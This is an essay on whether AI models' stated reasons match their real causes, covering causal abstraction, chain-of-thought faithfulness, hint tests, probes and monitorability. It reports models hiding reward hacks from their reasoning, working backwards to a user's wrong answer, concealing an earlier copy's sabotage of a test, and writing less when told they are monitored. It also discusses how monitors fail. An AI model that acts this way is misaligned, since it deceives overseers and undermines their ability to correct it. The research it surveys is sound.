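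A made-up network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, shows how this works. The hypothesis is that it first computes s = a + b and then outputs s + c. The network has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = a + b + 3c,  h₂ = a + b − c,

and it outputs their average, which is a + b + c. Neither neuron holds a + b by itself, so a researcher who checked them one at a time would not find it.

An alignment map, φ, is an invertible function that rewrites the network's hidden state as a new set of variables, some of which the researcher pairs with variables in the algorithm. In this case a suitable map is

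φ(h₁, h₂) = ((h₁ + 3h₂)/4, (h₁ − h₂)/4) = (s, c).

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base x and a source x′. The researcher runs the network on both, replaces the base's value of s with the source's value, and converts the result back into neurons:

h* = φ⁻¹(s(x′), c(x)).

The network then finishes its computation from h*. The hypothesis passes if the output equals s(x′) + c(x), which is what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

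Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input be (5, 4, 2). On the base, the neurons have values (12, 0), which φ maps to s = 3 and c = 3. On the source, they have values (15, 7), which φ maps to s = 9 and c = 2. Replacing the base's s with the source's gives s = 9 and c = 3, which corresponds to neuron values (18, 6). The network then outputs 12, matching the algorithm's 9 + 3. Copying the source's first neuron directly, without φ, would instead give neuron values (15, 0) and an output of 7.5, which fits no sensible account of how the network adds.

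Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the share that come out right, called the interchange intervention accuracy. A high score is evidence about the network's steps that its outputs alone could not provide. For example, a rival algorithm that first computes t = b + c and then adds a gives the same answer to every sum. But the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same hidden state, (12, 0), while t is 5 for the first and 4 for the second, so no map could extract t from the hidden state. If this network could talk and reported that it had added the last two numbers first, it would be wrong.

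### When almost any algorithm fits

Nobody knows the right map for a real network in advance, so Geiger and colleagues train one, adjusting it until the network's outputs after interchange interventions match the algorithm's. Their maps were linear, so each new variable is a weighted sum of activations, as in the example. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without that restriction.

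They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that every possible output is reachable from some state of each layer. A sufficiently complicated map can then, in effect, identify which inputs a hidden state came from and send each swapped combination to a state that happens to produce the required answer. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that the network solves the task correctly.

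The theorem doesn't apply to the two-neuron adder because the adder doesn't keep a and b separate. It would apply to a layer of three neurons that copied a, b and c. At that layer, the hypotheses about s and t would both pass perfectly, even with linear maps, although the network had not yet added anything.

Sutter and colleagues then showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. In one task, a model completes a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. The team tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the larger ones had learned the task. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm fitted models of every size, and it fitted perfectly when the weights were still random. A network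 with random weights has no method for choosing between Juana and Kristi, so the map must have supplied it.

In another experiment, the task was to say whether the items were equal in both of two pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the relevant variables looked easy to find in the early layers and hard to find in the third. The difference disappeared with more powerful maps. A researcher's conclusion about where the network keeps a variable would therefore have depended partly on the choice of map.

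One response is to allow only linear maps. Some evidence supports this. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this result favors linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they too may learn some of it themselves. Networks also appear to encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those concepts.

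Testing on new material is a better safeguard. The flexible maps did well on held-out sentences with familiar names but poorly on sentences with names that had not appeared in their training, which suggests that they had memorized facts about particular names. A working map is therefore almost no evidence that a network uses a given algorithm. The evidence is much stronger if the map is simple, works on a new kind of input and fails on an untrained copy of the network.

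### Which belief did it?

A running total is much simpler than a belief. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), points out that a system can believe it is hot outside, want it to be hot outside, or assign a probability of one half to its being hot outside. All three involve the same concepts but lead to different actions, so a list of active concepts would not be enough to explain what the system does.

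An older worry is that networks have no beliefs of the kind reason-level accounts need. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. They took no position on whether human memory works that way.

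"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" argues that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, commits us to beliefs that have a meaning, that a person can gain or lose one at a time, and that may or may not play a causal role on a given occasion. For example, Alice goes to her office, where she believes she can both send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant. She wants to do both, but common sense allows that only the wish to see her assistant moved her, even though she would have gone for the e-mail if he had been away. Similarly, Inspector Clouseau has two pieces of evidence that the butler is lying: the hotel where the butler claims to have stayed is closed, and the train he claims to have taken no longer runs. Common sense assumes there is a fact about which one Clouseau relied on.

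Next, they built a network for which such questions seem to have no answer. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur", true or false. It also correctly judged "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training. Every hidden unit and many connections took part in every answer. No part of the network stored the fact that dogs have fur, so they argued that it made no sense to ask whether that fact had played a role in some other answer. They trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's throughout, and the differences did not correspond to the extra fact.

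If a language model were like this, Davidson's distinction would fail, because the model might have two beliefs that both support an action, with no fact about which one it acted on. Critics can reject any of three steps in the argument, starting with its account of common sense.

Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a way to reject that picture. His example is the Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbors. Small shapes called gliders appear to travel across the grid. The rule applies only to cells, but tracking gliders takes far less work than calculating every cell and still lets a person predict the grid. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it can be used to describe the data more briefly than a complete list would. Beliefs are real in this sense if attributing them makes behavior much easier to predict, whether or not a separate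 inner state corresponds to each one. By contrast, Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

Dennett's reply preserves beliefs, but it may not preserve the difference between the belief Alice acted on and the one she had but didn't act on. If all her behavior fits both explanations equally well, there may be no further pattern to show which is correct. This is a serious problem for an overseer, who may need to know whether a model deleted a file because it was confused or because it wanted to escape monitoring, when either would have led to the deletion.

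The second step is the claim that these networks contain no separate beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues considered several places where the beliefs might be. A pattern of activity in the hidden units is too short-lived, because people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials while rarely thinking about it. A disposition to produce the pattern lasts long enough, but they could not see how one disposition could be active in an inference while another stayed idle. They admitted that a network might have a hidden code that stored each belief separately, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they left the search to their critics.

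In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. His definition requires, roughly, that one inner state underlie all the responses that a piece of knowledge explains. Davies thought neural networks could not meet it. Tacit knowledge requires less than belief, so Budding's argument doesn't refute the second step, but it suggests that conclusions about small networks from 1990 may not carry over to language models.

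Another objection was that such networks can't learn one fact at a time, as Henry can when someone tells him that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Language models can learn a single fact from a prompt or through further training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that training models on invented documents that present a false claim as true often, but not always, implants what they consider a genuine belief. But a model might acquire a belief individually and still store it in weights that also store many others, so this result doesn't settle whether the belief can act separately.

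The last step infers that there are no beliefs from the absence of separate states. A theory can be badly wrong about something that exists. Copernicus overturned Ptolemy's account of the planets, and nobody concluded that there were no planets. Ramsey and colleagues acknowledge that no general rule separates cases like the planets from cases like phlogiston, and that people have to judge how different the new theory's entities are from the old ones. The philosopher William Lycan would give up much of the common-sense account of belief and still talk about beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues object that by his standard phlogiston would exist too, and would turn out to be oxygen. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, notes that arguments of this kind also depend on folk psychology being a theory.

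The argument is more convincing against the assumption that there is always a fact about which belief caused a decision than against beliefs in general. Such a fact might exist for some pairs of beliefs in a model and not for others, and researchers would have to intervene on the model to find out.

### Testing "because it believed that"

The sentence "it approved the invoice because it believed that the amounts matched" is a testable causal claim only if it implies what the model would have done without the belief. An experimenter also needs a way to remove the belief without otherwise affecting the decision. Changing the amount on the invoice usually works, but the model might reject an absurdly large amount simply because it looks suspicious. The belief's effect on the decision should also persist when the invoice changes in ways that leave the belief in place, such as writing the amount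 in words. If the experimenter intervenes on activations instead, the map that identifies the belief should already have worked on invoices unlike those used to fit it.

Removing a reason to see whether the decision changes can fail to identify the reason that caused it, as Alice's trip to the office shows. If her assistant had been away, she would have gone anyway to send her e-mail, so removing the wish that moved her would have changed nothing. The same problem arises with an invoice model that approves if either the amount is right or the supplier is familiar, and rejects only if both are bad. When both are good, changing just one doesn't alter the approval, so these tests don't show whether the amount, the supplier's name or both led to it. The model might check the amount first and consider the name only if the amount is wrong, or the other way round.

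An experimenter with access to the network can prevent the idle reason from taking over. The experimenter records the activations through which the name could influence the decision in the original run, changes the amount on the invoice, and runs the model again with the recorded activations restored. If the name was idle in the original run, it stays idle, and the model now rejects the invoice. The experimenter then repeats the test with the roles of the name and the amount swapped.

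| What led to the original approval | Name's influence held fixed, amount changed | Amount's influence held fixed, name changed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the amount | Rejects | Approves |
| Only the name | Approves | Rejects |
| Both, each sufficient | Approves | Approves |

If the model approved the invoice because of the amount alone, as it stated, the experiment should give the result in the first row. Any other row would refute the statement, even though the amount did match and a match is a good reason to approve. The test works only if the experimenter can hold one influence fixed without disturbing the other. If the network mixes the two so thoroughly that nobody can do this, the experiment can't check the claim that the model approved because of the amount and not the name. It can still check the claim that the model approved because of the amount or the name, since the model rejects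 invoices on which both are bad.

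## Stated reasons, confabulation and faithfulness

Most overseers can't run an experiment like that and have only the model's words, so they need to know how often a stated reason matches what caused the output. Psychologists have been asking this about people since the 1970s, and researchers now test language models in much the same way.

### How people explain their choices

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson set out the early evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 people in a store examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings, chose the best pair and explained their choice. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the experimenters asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no.

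In another study, students memorized pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Learning "ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to make them think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across several such pairs, memorizing the words raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students rarely mentioned the words when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

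Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what causes their judgments, so they name a cause that seems plausible. They pointed out that outsiders who only heard about an experiment tended to name the same causes as the people who took part. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a person's explanation may be correct only because the real cause also seems plausible.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) got people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of these trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. People immediately noticed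 only about 13% of the switches, or about a quarter if we include people who later said they had suspected something. Their reasons for the switched choices were about as detailed and confident as their reasons for the real ones. One man explained a switched choice by saying he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

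These explanations are confabulations, meaning that they sound sincere but don't track the real cause. The same method works on language models, even better than it does on people. A researcher changes something that nobody would regard as a good reason, checks that it affects the choice, and sees whether the explanation mentions it. In 1978 the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson's effects showed up only in comparisons between groups, so no single shopper could have noticed them. With a model, researchers can ask the same question with and without the change, which shows much more directly whether that answer depended on it.

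Neither the error rates nor the explanation for them carries over to models. A person in the photograph experiment gave reasons after choosing, whereas a model usually writes its chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought therefore looks more like thinking aloud, which psychologists tend to trust more than explanations given afterwards, but it deserves that trust only if the model hasn't already settled on an answer. The word "confabulation" implies only that a model's explanation sounds sincere, not that the model is sincere.

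### Faithfulness and the hint test

Faithfulness is how well a stated reason matches what produced the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break it down into four requirements. First, replacing any step of the reasoning with its opposite should change the answer. Second, the answer should depend on the stated reasoning rather than on something the model left out. Third, the reasoning should disclose every critical cause, though not every internal computation. Fourth, the reasoning should be sound. This last requirement fits awkwardly with the others, because a model that accurately reports its bad reasoning is being faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that soundness isn't a strict requirement.

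Nobody can check all of this for a real decision, but the hint test can detect one kind of omission. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option, h. Write a for the first answer and a′ for the second. The answer flips if a ≠ h and a′ = h, and the model's faithfulness score is

F = (flips where the reasoning mentions the hint) / (all flips).

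Answers that were already h don't count, because the hint may have made no difference to them.

Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so a hint may not have caused every change to the option it suggests. Suppose that after a hint is added to 100 four-option questions, 30 answers change to the hinted option and 4 change to one of the two remaining options. If chance changes are equally likely to land on any option, about 2 of the 30 were due to chance and the hint caused about 28. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 7 of those 28, the corrected score is 7/28, or 25%.

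*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) was an early study in this style. The researchers biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by suggesting a wrong answer, or by giving worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations the researchers read mentioned the bias.

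Those models predate reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two of these with six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. After a correction like the one above, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of flips and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The scores were lower (20% and 29%) for the hints that would most worry an overseer, such as an answer obtained through unauthorized access. Claude's unfaithful explanations were longer on average than its faithful ones, so it wasn't leaving out the hint to save space.

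Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six environments where it could earn a reward by exploiting a flaw, such as a hint pointing to a wrong answer that the grader would accept. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six environments, it mentioned the exploit in under 2% of its chains of thought, so an overseer reading them would almost never have found out about it.

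Hint tests can still make a model look less faithful than it is, a warning that Barez and colleagues attribute to other researchers. Leaving out the hint isn't always a falsehood, and some of the considerations a model does mention may also have affected its answer. The scores also depend heavily on who or what decides whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that changing this classifier alone can shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. Comparing scores from different studies is therefore risky, but a figure like 2% is too low for such differences to explain away.

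### Calculating, guessing and working backwards

The hint test shows that a model used a hint, but not how. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to examine how a model uses a hint, in the same study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that included the 36 + 59 example. They gave the model arithmetic problems that involved rounding a number down. In the hardest, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round the result down, supposedly using a calculator it didn't have. In one version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and gotten 4.

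| Problem | What the model wrote | What the attribution graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × √0.64 | The square root is 0.8 | Features for the square root of 64 contributed to the result |
| 5 × cos(23423) | A value for the cosine, as if from a calculator | No sign that the model had calculated a cosine |
| 5 × cos(23423), and the user got 4 | The cosine is 0.8, and 5 × 0.8 = 4 | The user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 contributed to the 0.8 |

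All three solutions look like ordinary step-by-step working. The graphs indicate that the model really calculated in the first, guessed in the second, and in the third chose a number that would give the user's answer. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755 and the correct answer is 3, so the model confirmed a wrong answer while appearing to check it.

In the third case, the two accounts contradict each other by the test set out earlier. If the user had got 3 instead of 4, a model working backwards would need a cosine of at least 0.6 but less than 0.8, while a model with a calculator would give the same cosine whatever the user said.

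The graph for working backwards is stronger evidence than the graph for the guess, because the researchers found a link in it from the user's 4 to the 0.8. The graph for the guess shows no calculation, but a graph can miss one. The examples cover only a few prompts on one small model from 2024, so they show that a model can do each of these things, but not how often it does.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

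If models often work backwards from an answer, that answer should be detectable before they write any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tested this in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (2026), using five small open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible. The team recorded activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" and trained a probe to predict the final answer from them.

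They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probes scored above 0.9 on most tasks and were nearly perfect at spotting anachronisms, but they scored only about 0.7 to 0.9 on logic puzzles. This fits with how much writing out the reasoning helped. It raised the accuracy of the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65% to 90% on the logic puzzles but made almost no difference on anachronisms. When a model needs the written steps, it seems to work out the answer as it writes them.

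Predicting an answer doesn't make the reasoning for it false. A mathematician may see at once that a statement is true and then write a valid proof. Cox and colleagues therefore steered the models along the probe's direction while the models wrote, which flipped more than half of the answers. Steering in random directions also flipped some, partly because a badly disturbed model guesses, but the probe's direction always flipped more. Some of the steered models invented facts to support the new answer. Others listed correct facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them, which suggests that the direction affected the answer as well as the argument. In a reasoning model, few answers flipped in either condition, so the finding may not extend to models that reason at length.

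In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) combined probes with the hint test to separate answers that flipped to match a hint, which they call motivated, from answers that would have matched it anyway. The chains of thought can look the same in both cases, and the researchers kept only those that didn't mention the hint. A probe that read activations before the model had written anything distinguished the two about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did from reading the full reasoning. A probe at the end of the reasoning did better.

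In one of the models, Qwen-3-8B, a probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning on one set of questions. Accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle, then rose to 95% near the end. The model seems to have returned to the hint just before answering, without ever mentioning it.

The comparison somewhat favored the probes, which had trained on thousands of labeled examples of the same kind, while GPT-5-nano had only a description of the task. A stronger model might have noticed more in the text. Mirtaheri and Belkin also don't know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features cause the motivated answers. But the results show that the activations contained information about the hint's effect that GPT-5-nano didn't get from the text.

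A prompt can also influence a decision without containing a hint. In *Faithful to the Persona, Unfaithful to the Decision*, Petrova and Burden studied models that recommended harmful products after a prompt told them to maximize profit. In their chains of thought, the models appeared to weigh safety against profit. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, Petrova and Burden traced most of the decision to one direction in the activations at layer 19 of 48. This direction represents the persona the prompt had set up. They found the same mechanism in four other models of similar size.

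Even here, replacing the content of the reasoning changed the outcomes about two-thirds as much as replacing the prompt did. Petrova and Burden conclude that such a model isn't lying, because the persona whose values it expresses also drives its decision. The reason-level account "it weighed the risks and judged them acceptable" would still mislead an overseer. It implies that a more serious risk would change the recommendation, when changing the prompt might matter more.

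### Influences that models leave out

The studies discussed so far found omissions that training had produced by accident, but Singhal and Kumar (2026) produced one deliberately in *Believe it or Not: Mechanistic Interpretability of Learned Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to use hints in multiple-choice questions and to write plausible reasoning that never mentioned them. The model got 98% of the questions right with hints and 38% without, and its reasoning gave readers no sign of what caused the 60-point difference.

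They then looked for the hidden behavior with interpretability tools that other researchers had built for the original model. Training had presumably added something wherever the tools failed to reproduce the new model's activations. Most of the change was in layers 20 to 23. But training had also changed harmless things such as the format of the answers, and the signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change. The tools located the change but couldn't separate hint-reading from formatting. If the researchers hadn't already known what they had trained the model to do, they would have learned little about its reasons.

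Many reasoning models produce both thinking and a final answer, and the thinking is often more candid. Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions with misleading hints and collected 10,506 responses that gave the hinted wrong answer. In 55.4% of these responses, words related to the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the answer. Such words appeared in both texts in 32.4% of responses and in neither in 11.8%. They very rarely appeared only in the answer. In 819 cases from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the thinking mentioned the hint 93% of the time and the answer never did.

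Where the models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. When it was a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both their thinking and their answer 59% of the time. When it was information they weren't supposed to have, they usually mentioned it only in their thinking. Young suspects that this omission is a side effect of training rather than deliberate deception, since rewards for good answers could teach a model to leave suspicious material out.

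Young's method probably overstates how often the model's reasoning acknowledges a hint's influence. Young searched for words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear in reasoning that doesn't acknowledge any influence, though the search would also have missed acknowledgments worded differently. Young also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, including those the model would have given anyway. The difference between the figures for the reasoning and the final answers is harder to dismiss, because the same method produced both. An overseer who sees only final answers will miss many acknowledgments in the reasoning.

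Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, measured how much a model's reasoning changes when its answer changes. Models answered factual questions after seeing a document with a false answer, and sometimes accepted that answer under one set of instructions but rejected it under another. In 71 such pairs of responses, the reasoning was almost as similar (0.784) as in pairs where the answer stayed the same (0.817). Unrelated pairs scored 0.140. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, gave the same facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki whether it rejected the claim that he was a politician or partly accepted it.

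The reasoning may still have had an effect. The same facts may be relevant to both answers, and the instructions differed in how far they told the model to rely on its own knowledge. But if the same argument accompanies opposite answers, an overseer can't use it to predict which one the model will give. The models' confidence ratings were slightly more informative. On obscure questions, the ratings were a little higher when the model had known the right answer beforehand, though this explained only about 2% of the variation.

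### Asking a model about its own state

Those confidence ratings suggest that models may have some access to their own internal states. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by adding a known concept to a model's activations and asking whether it noticed anything. In one trial, Lindsey added a pattern associated with text in capital letters. The model reported something like a thought about shouting before it had written anything else that could have revealed the concept.

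The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the added concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It almost never reported an added concept when there wasn't one. Guessing can't easily explain this result, so some of its reports must have depended on its activations. But it failed in most trials, and nobody outside the experiment would know whether a given report depended on its activations.

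Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and explain why it had chosen it. So the model seems to have checked the word against its earlier activations, while the people holding the wrong photograph mostly failed to check it against their earlier choice. But the reason the model gave was invented, so a model may be able to tell that it intended something without knowing why.

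Lindsey's tests used states that researchers had created, which may be easier to notice than the ordinary causes of a decision. In the addition example, the model had no apparent access to the parallel paths it had just used. Asking a model why it deleted a file is closer to the addition case than to the test with capital letters.

### When unfaithful reasoning is still useful

An overseer doesn't always need a faithful explanation. Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's text can predict the important properties of its behavior. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include evidence from a system's actions as well. Suppose a model processing invoices writes that a supplier is an old customer and that the amounts match, though only the first point affected its decision. The explanation is unfaithful, but a fraud investigator who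 reads it will still learn to check the supplier's name.

In August 2025, the evaluation group METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that a model can't easily hide what it is thinking about if it needs to write in order to think. Most hint tests use hints so simple that a model can follow them without writing anything about them. METR used harder hints, which gave away the answer only after some work. The models nearly always wrote out some of that work, and a reader could usually tell that they had used the hint even when they didn't admit that it had influenced them.

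*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) doesn't require the chain of thought to be completely faithful, as long as a dangerous task would force the model to reason in readable text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the text and whether it includes all the reasoning the model needed for its answer, and treats faithfulness separately. Monitoring also works to some extent in practice. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors caught more when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only the model's actions, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

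This doesn't contradict the finding by Chen and colleagues that Claude's unfaithful explanations were longer, because a long text can leave out a simple hint and still reveal a complicated plan. METR's argument is much weaker for simple influences. A supplier's familiar name or a persona set by a prompt can sway a decision in a single step, so neither has to appear in the text. Overseers who ask for a model's reasons often want to know about such influences.

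Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence for one of these properties doesn't establish the other. In their first case study, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in computer code. Removing a direction linked to identifying a flaw changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated step affected the verdict. The team then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Although the jury was given the right answer, it agreed with the human verdict only 42% of the time. Always choosing the most common verdict would have agreed 53% of the time.

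In one case, the model claimed that hidden null characters in text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury accepted this unanimously, but two human reviewers rejected it because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. The model may have reported its reasoning accurately, but the jury did not detect that the reasoning was wrong.

The second case study involved hints from an authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success may not have depended on the reasoning. Seven analyses of the network also failed to find a compact mechanism behind the changes. Neither the monitor's success nor these analyses showed that the reasoning was faithful.

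An overseer therefore has to decide what to use the stated reason for. A monitor with a good record on similar cases may be enough to stop harmful actions as they happen, whether or not the reasoning is faithful. But to find out why a model acted, and so how to fix it, the overseer needs evidence that the stated reason was a cause of the action, which a good record of catching bad behavior doesn't provide.

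### Models that need fewer written steps

METR's defense depends on how much a model can do without writing anything down, and that amount grew quickly in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out any steps. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

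In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues report that models reason better without writing when the base model, the model before later training, is better at predicting text. Some changes to a network's architecture have the same effect. Predicting text well is the main goal of early training, so companies are unlikely to give it up to keep reasoning readable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence of this relationship and urges every leading lab to publish its own figures.

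Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models struggled to follow instructions about their chains of thought, and called this good news for monitoring. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. In the institute's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网 notes, those models were following explicit instructions, and the institute gave no figures for how often they leave content out in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were being monitored.

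Researchers had expected something like this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that further reinforcement learning could make reasoning less readable, and that rewarding answers for looking good could indirectly change the reasoning too. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drawing on interviews with 25 experts, concluded that the conditions current oversight depends on are likely to erode. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

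Written reasoning still has some use. Many tasks take far longer than 40 minutes, and the measurement covers only mathematics, so a model planning something long and complicated may have to write much of it down. The change matters most for single decisions, such as approving an invoice or deleting a file. These take much less thought than a competition problem, so a capable model could make them before writing any explanation.

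Extra training may restore some of a model's lost monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model for writing reasoning from which its output is easier to predict. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them because researchers had trained it to evade a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning caused the output. A made-up justification for an answer the model had already chosen would also make that answer easy to predict, so this training could improve monitorability without making stated reasons more faithful.

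## Reasons inferred from behavior

An overseer who doubts a model's explanations can instead infer its reasons from its behavior. A good inferred reason is a simple factor that predicts this behavior across many situations, whether or not the model mentions it.

The same act can fit many motives. A model that warns a customer about a hidden fee might care about the customer or only want to look trustworthy. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), researchers prompted a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to act out moral profiles like those in role-playing games, such as "Lawful Neutral". They then trained a classifier to infer the profile from the behavior. The classifier recognized evil profiles most reliably and often confused good ones with neutral ones, since people help each other out of kindness, habit or calculation. Llama's safety training may have exaggerated the contrast by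 making the model play evil characters in a hesitant, recognizable way. None of the profiles described an agent that had misunderstood its task, which is often the first possibility an overseer has to consider after a harmful act.

### Mistakes, misalignment and how to tell them apart

In 2026 a group of researchers called this kind of investigation "model incrimination". They later switched to "model forensics", a more neutral name for work that can also clear a model. They aim to distinguish misalignment from a mistake, which depends on whether the model knew it was violating the user's intent. Showing that the model acted deliberately is not enough, because it can delete a file deliberately in the belief that the user wants it gone. Some cases are hard to classify, as Anthropic found when it revised its assessment of its security incidents.

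The investigator first reads many transcripts by hand, including the chains of thought, to see how the model interprets its situation, as Aditya and Gerson recommend in *Why Did My Model Do That?*. Unfaithful reasoning matters less here than it would as final evidence, because the reading only has to suggest hypotheses. The investigator then edits the prompt or the surroundings, one factor at a time, and counts how often the behavior recurs. The useful edits are those for which rival hypotheses predict different results. The investigator then tries combinations of edits. Nobody can check the answer against a model's true motive, so *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement among independent experiments.

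A case involving DeepSeek R1 shows why the experiments should be independent. While taking a simple mathematics test, R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself, which had made the questions too easy so that nobody could assess the model's suitability for autonomous weapons. When researchers asked R1 whether it had noticed anything suspicious, it said no in 46.9% of runs. Its chains of thought kept returning to the idea that it was the same model as the earlier copy and ought to be consistent with it, although an objection to weapons would also explain its answers well.

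Aditya and Gerson therefore rewrote the note so that a whistleblowing developer had done the tampering. R1's rate of concealment fell to 7.4%, while other models' rates fell by at most half. R1 expressed doubts about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), which suggests that the difference wasn't just due to R1 trusting its own notes more. In a separate experiment, the researchers left the note unchanged and repeatedly regenerated any sentence in which R1 mentioned the earlier copy. Concealment fell to 33.0%. Rewriting a note and interfering with a chain of thought can go wrong in different ways, so the same conclusion from both is stronger evidence than it would be from two versions of either.

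### Why Kimi K2.5 warned investors

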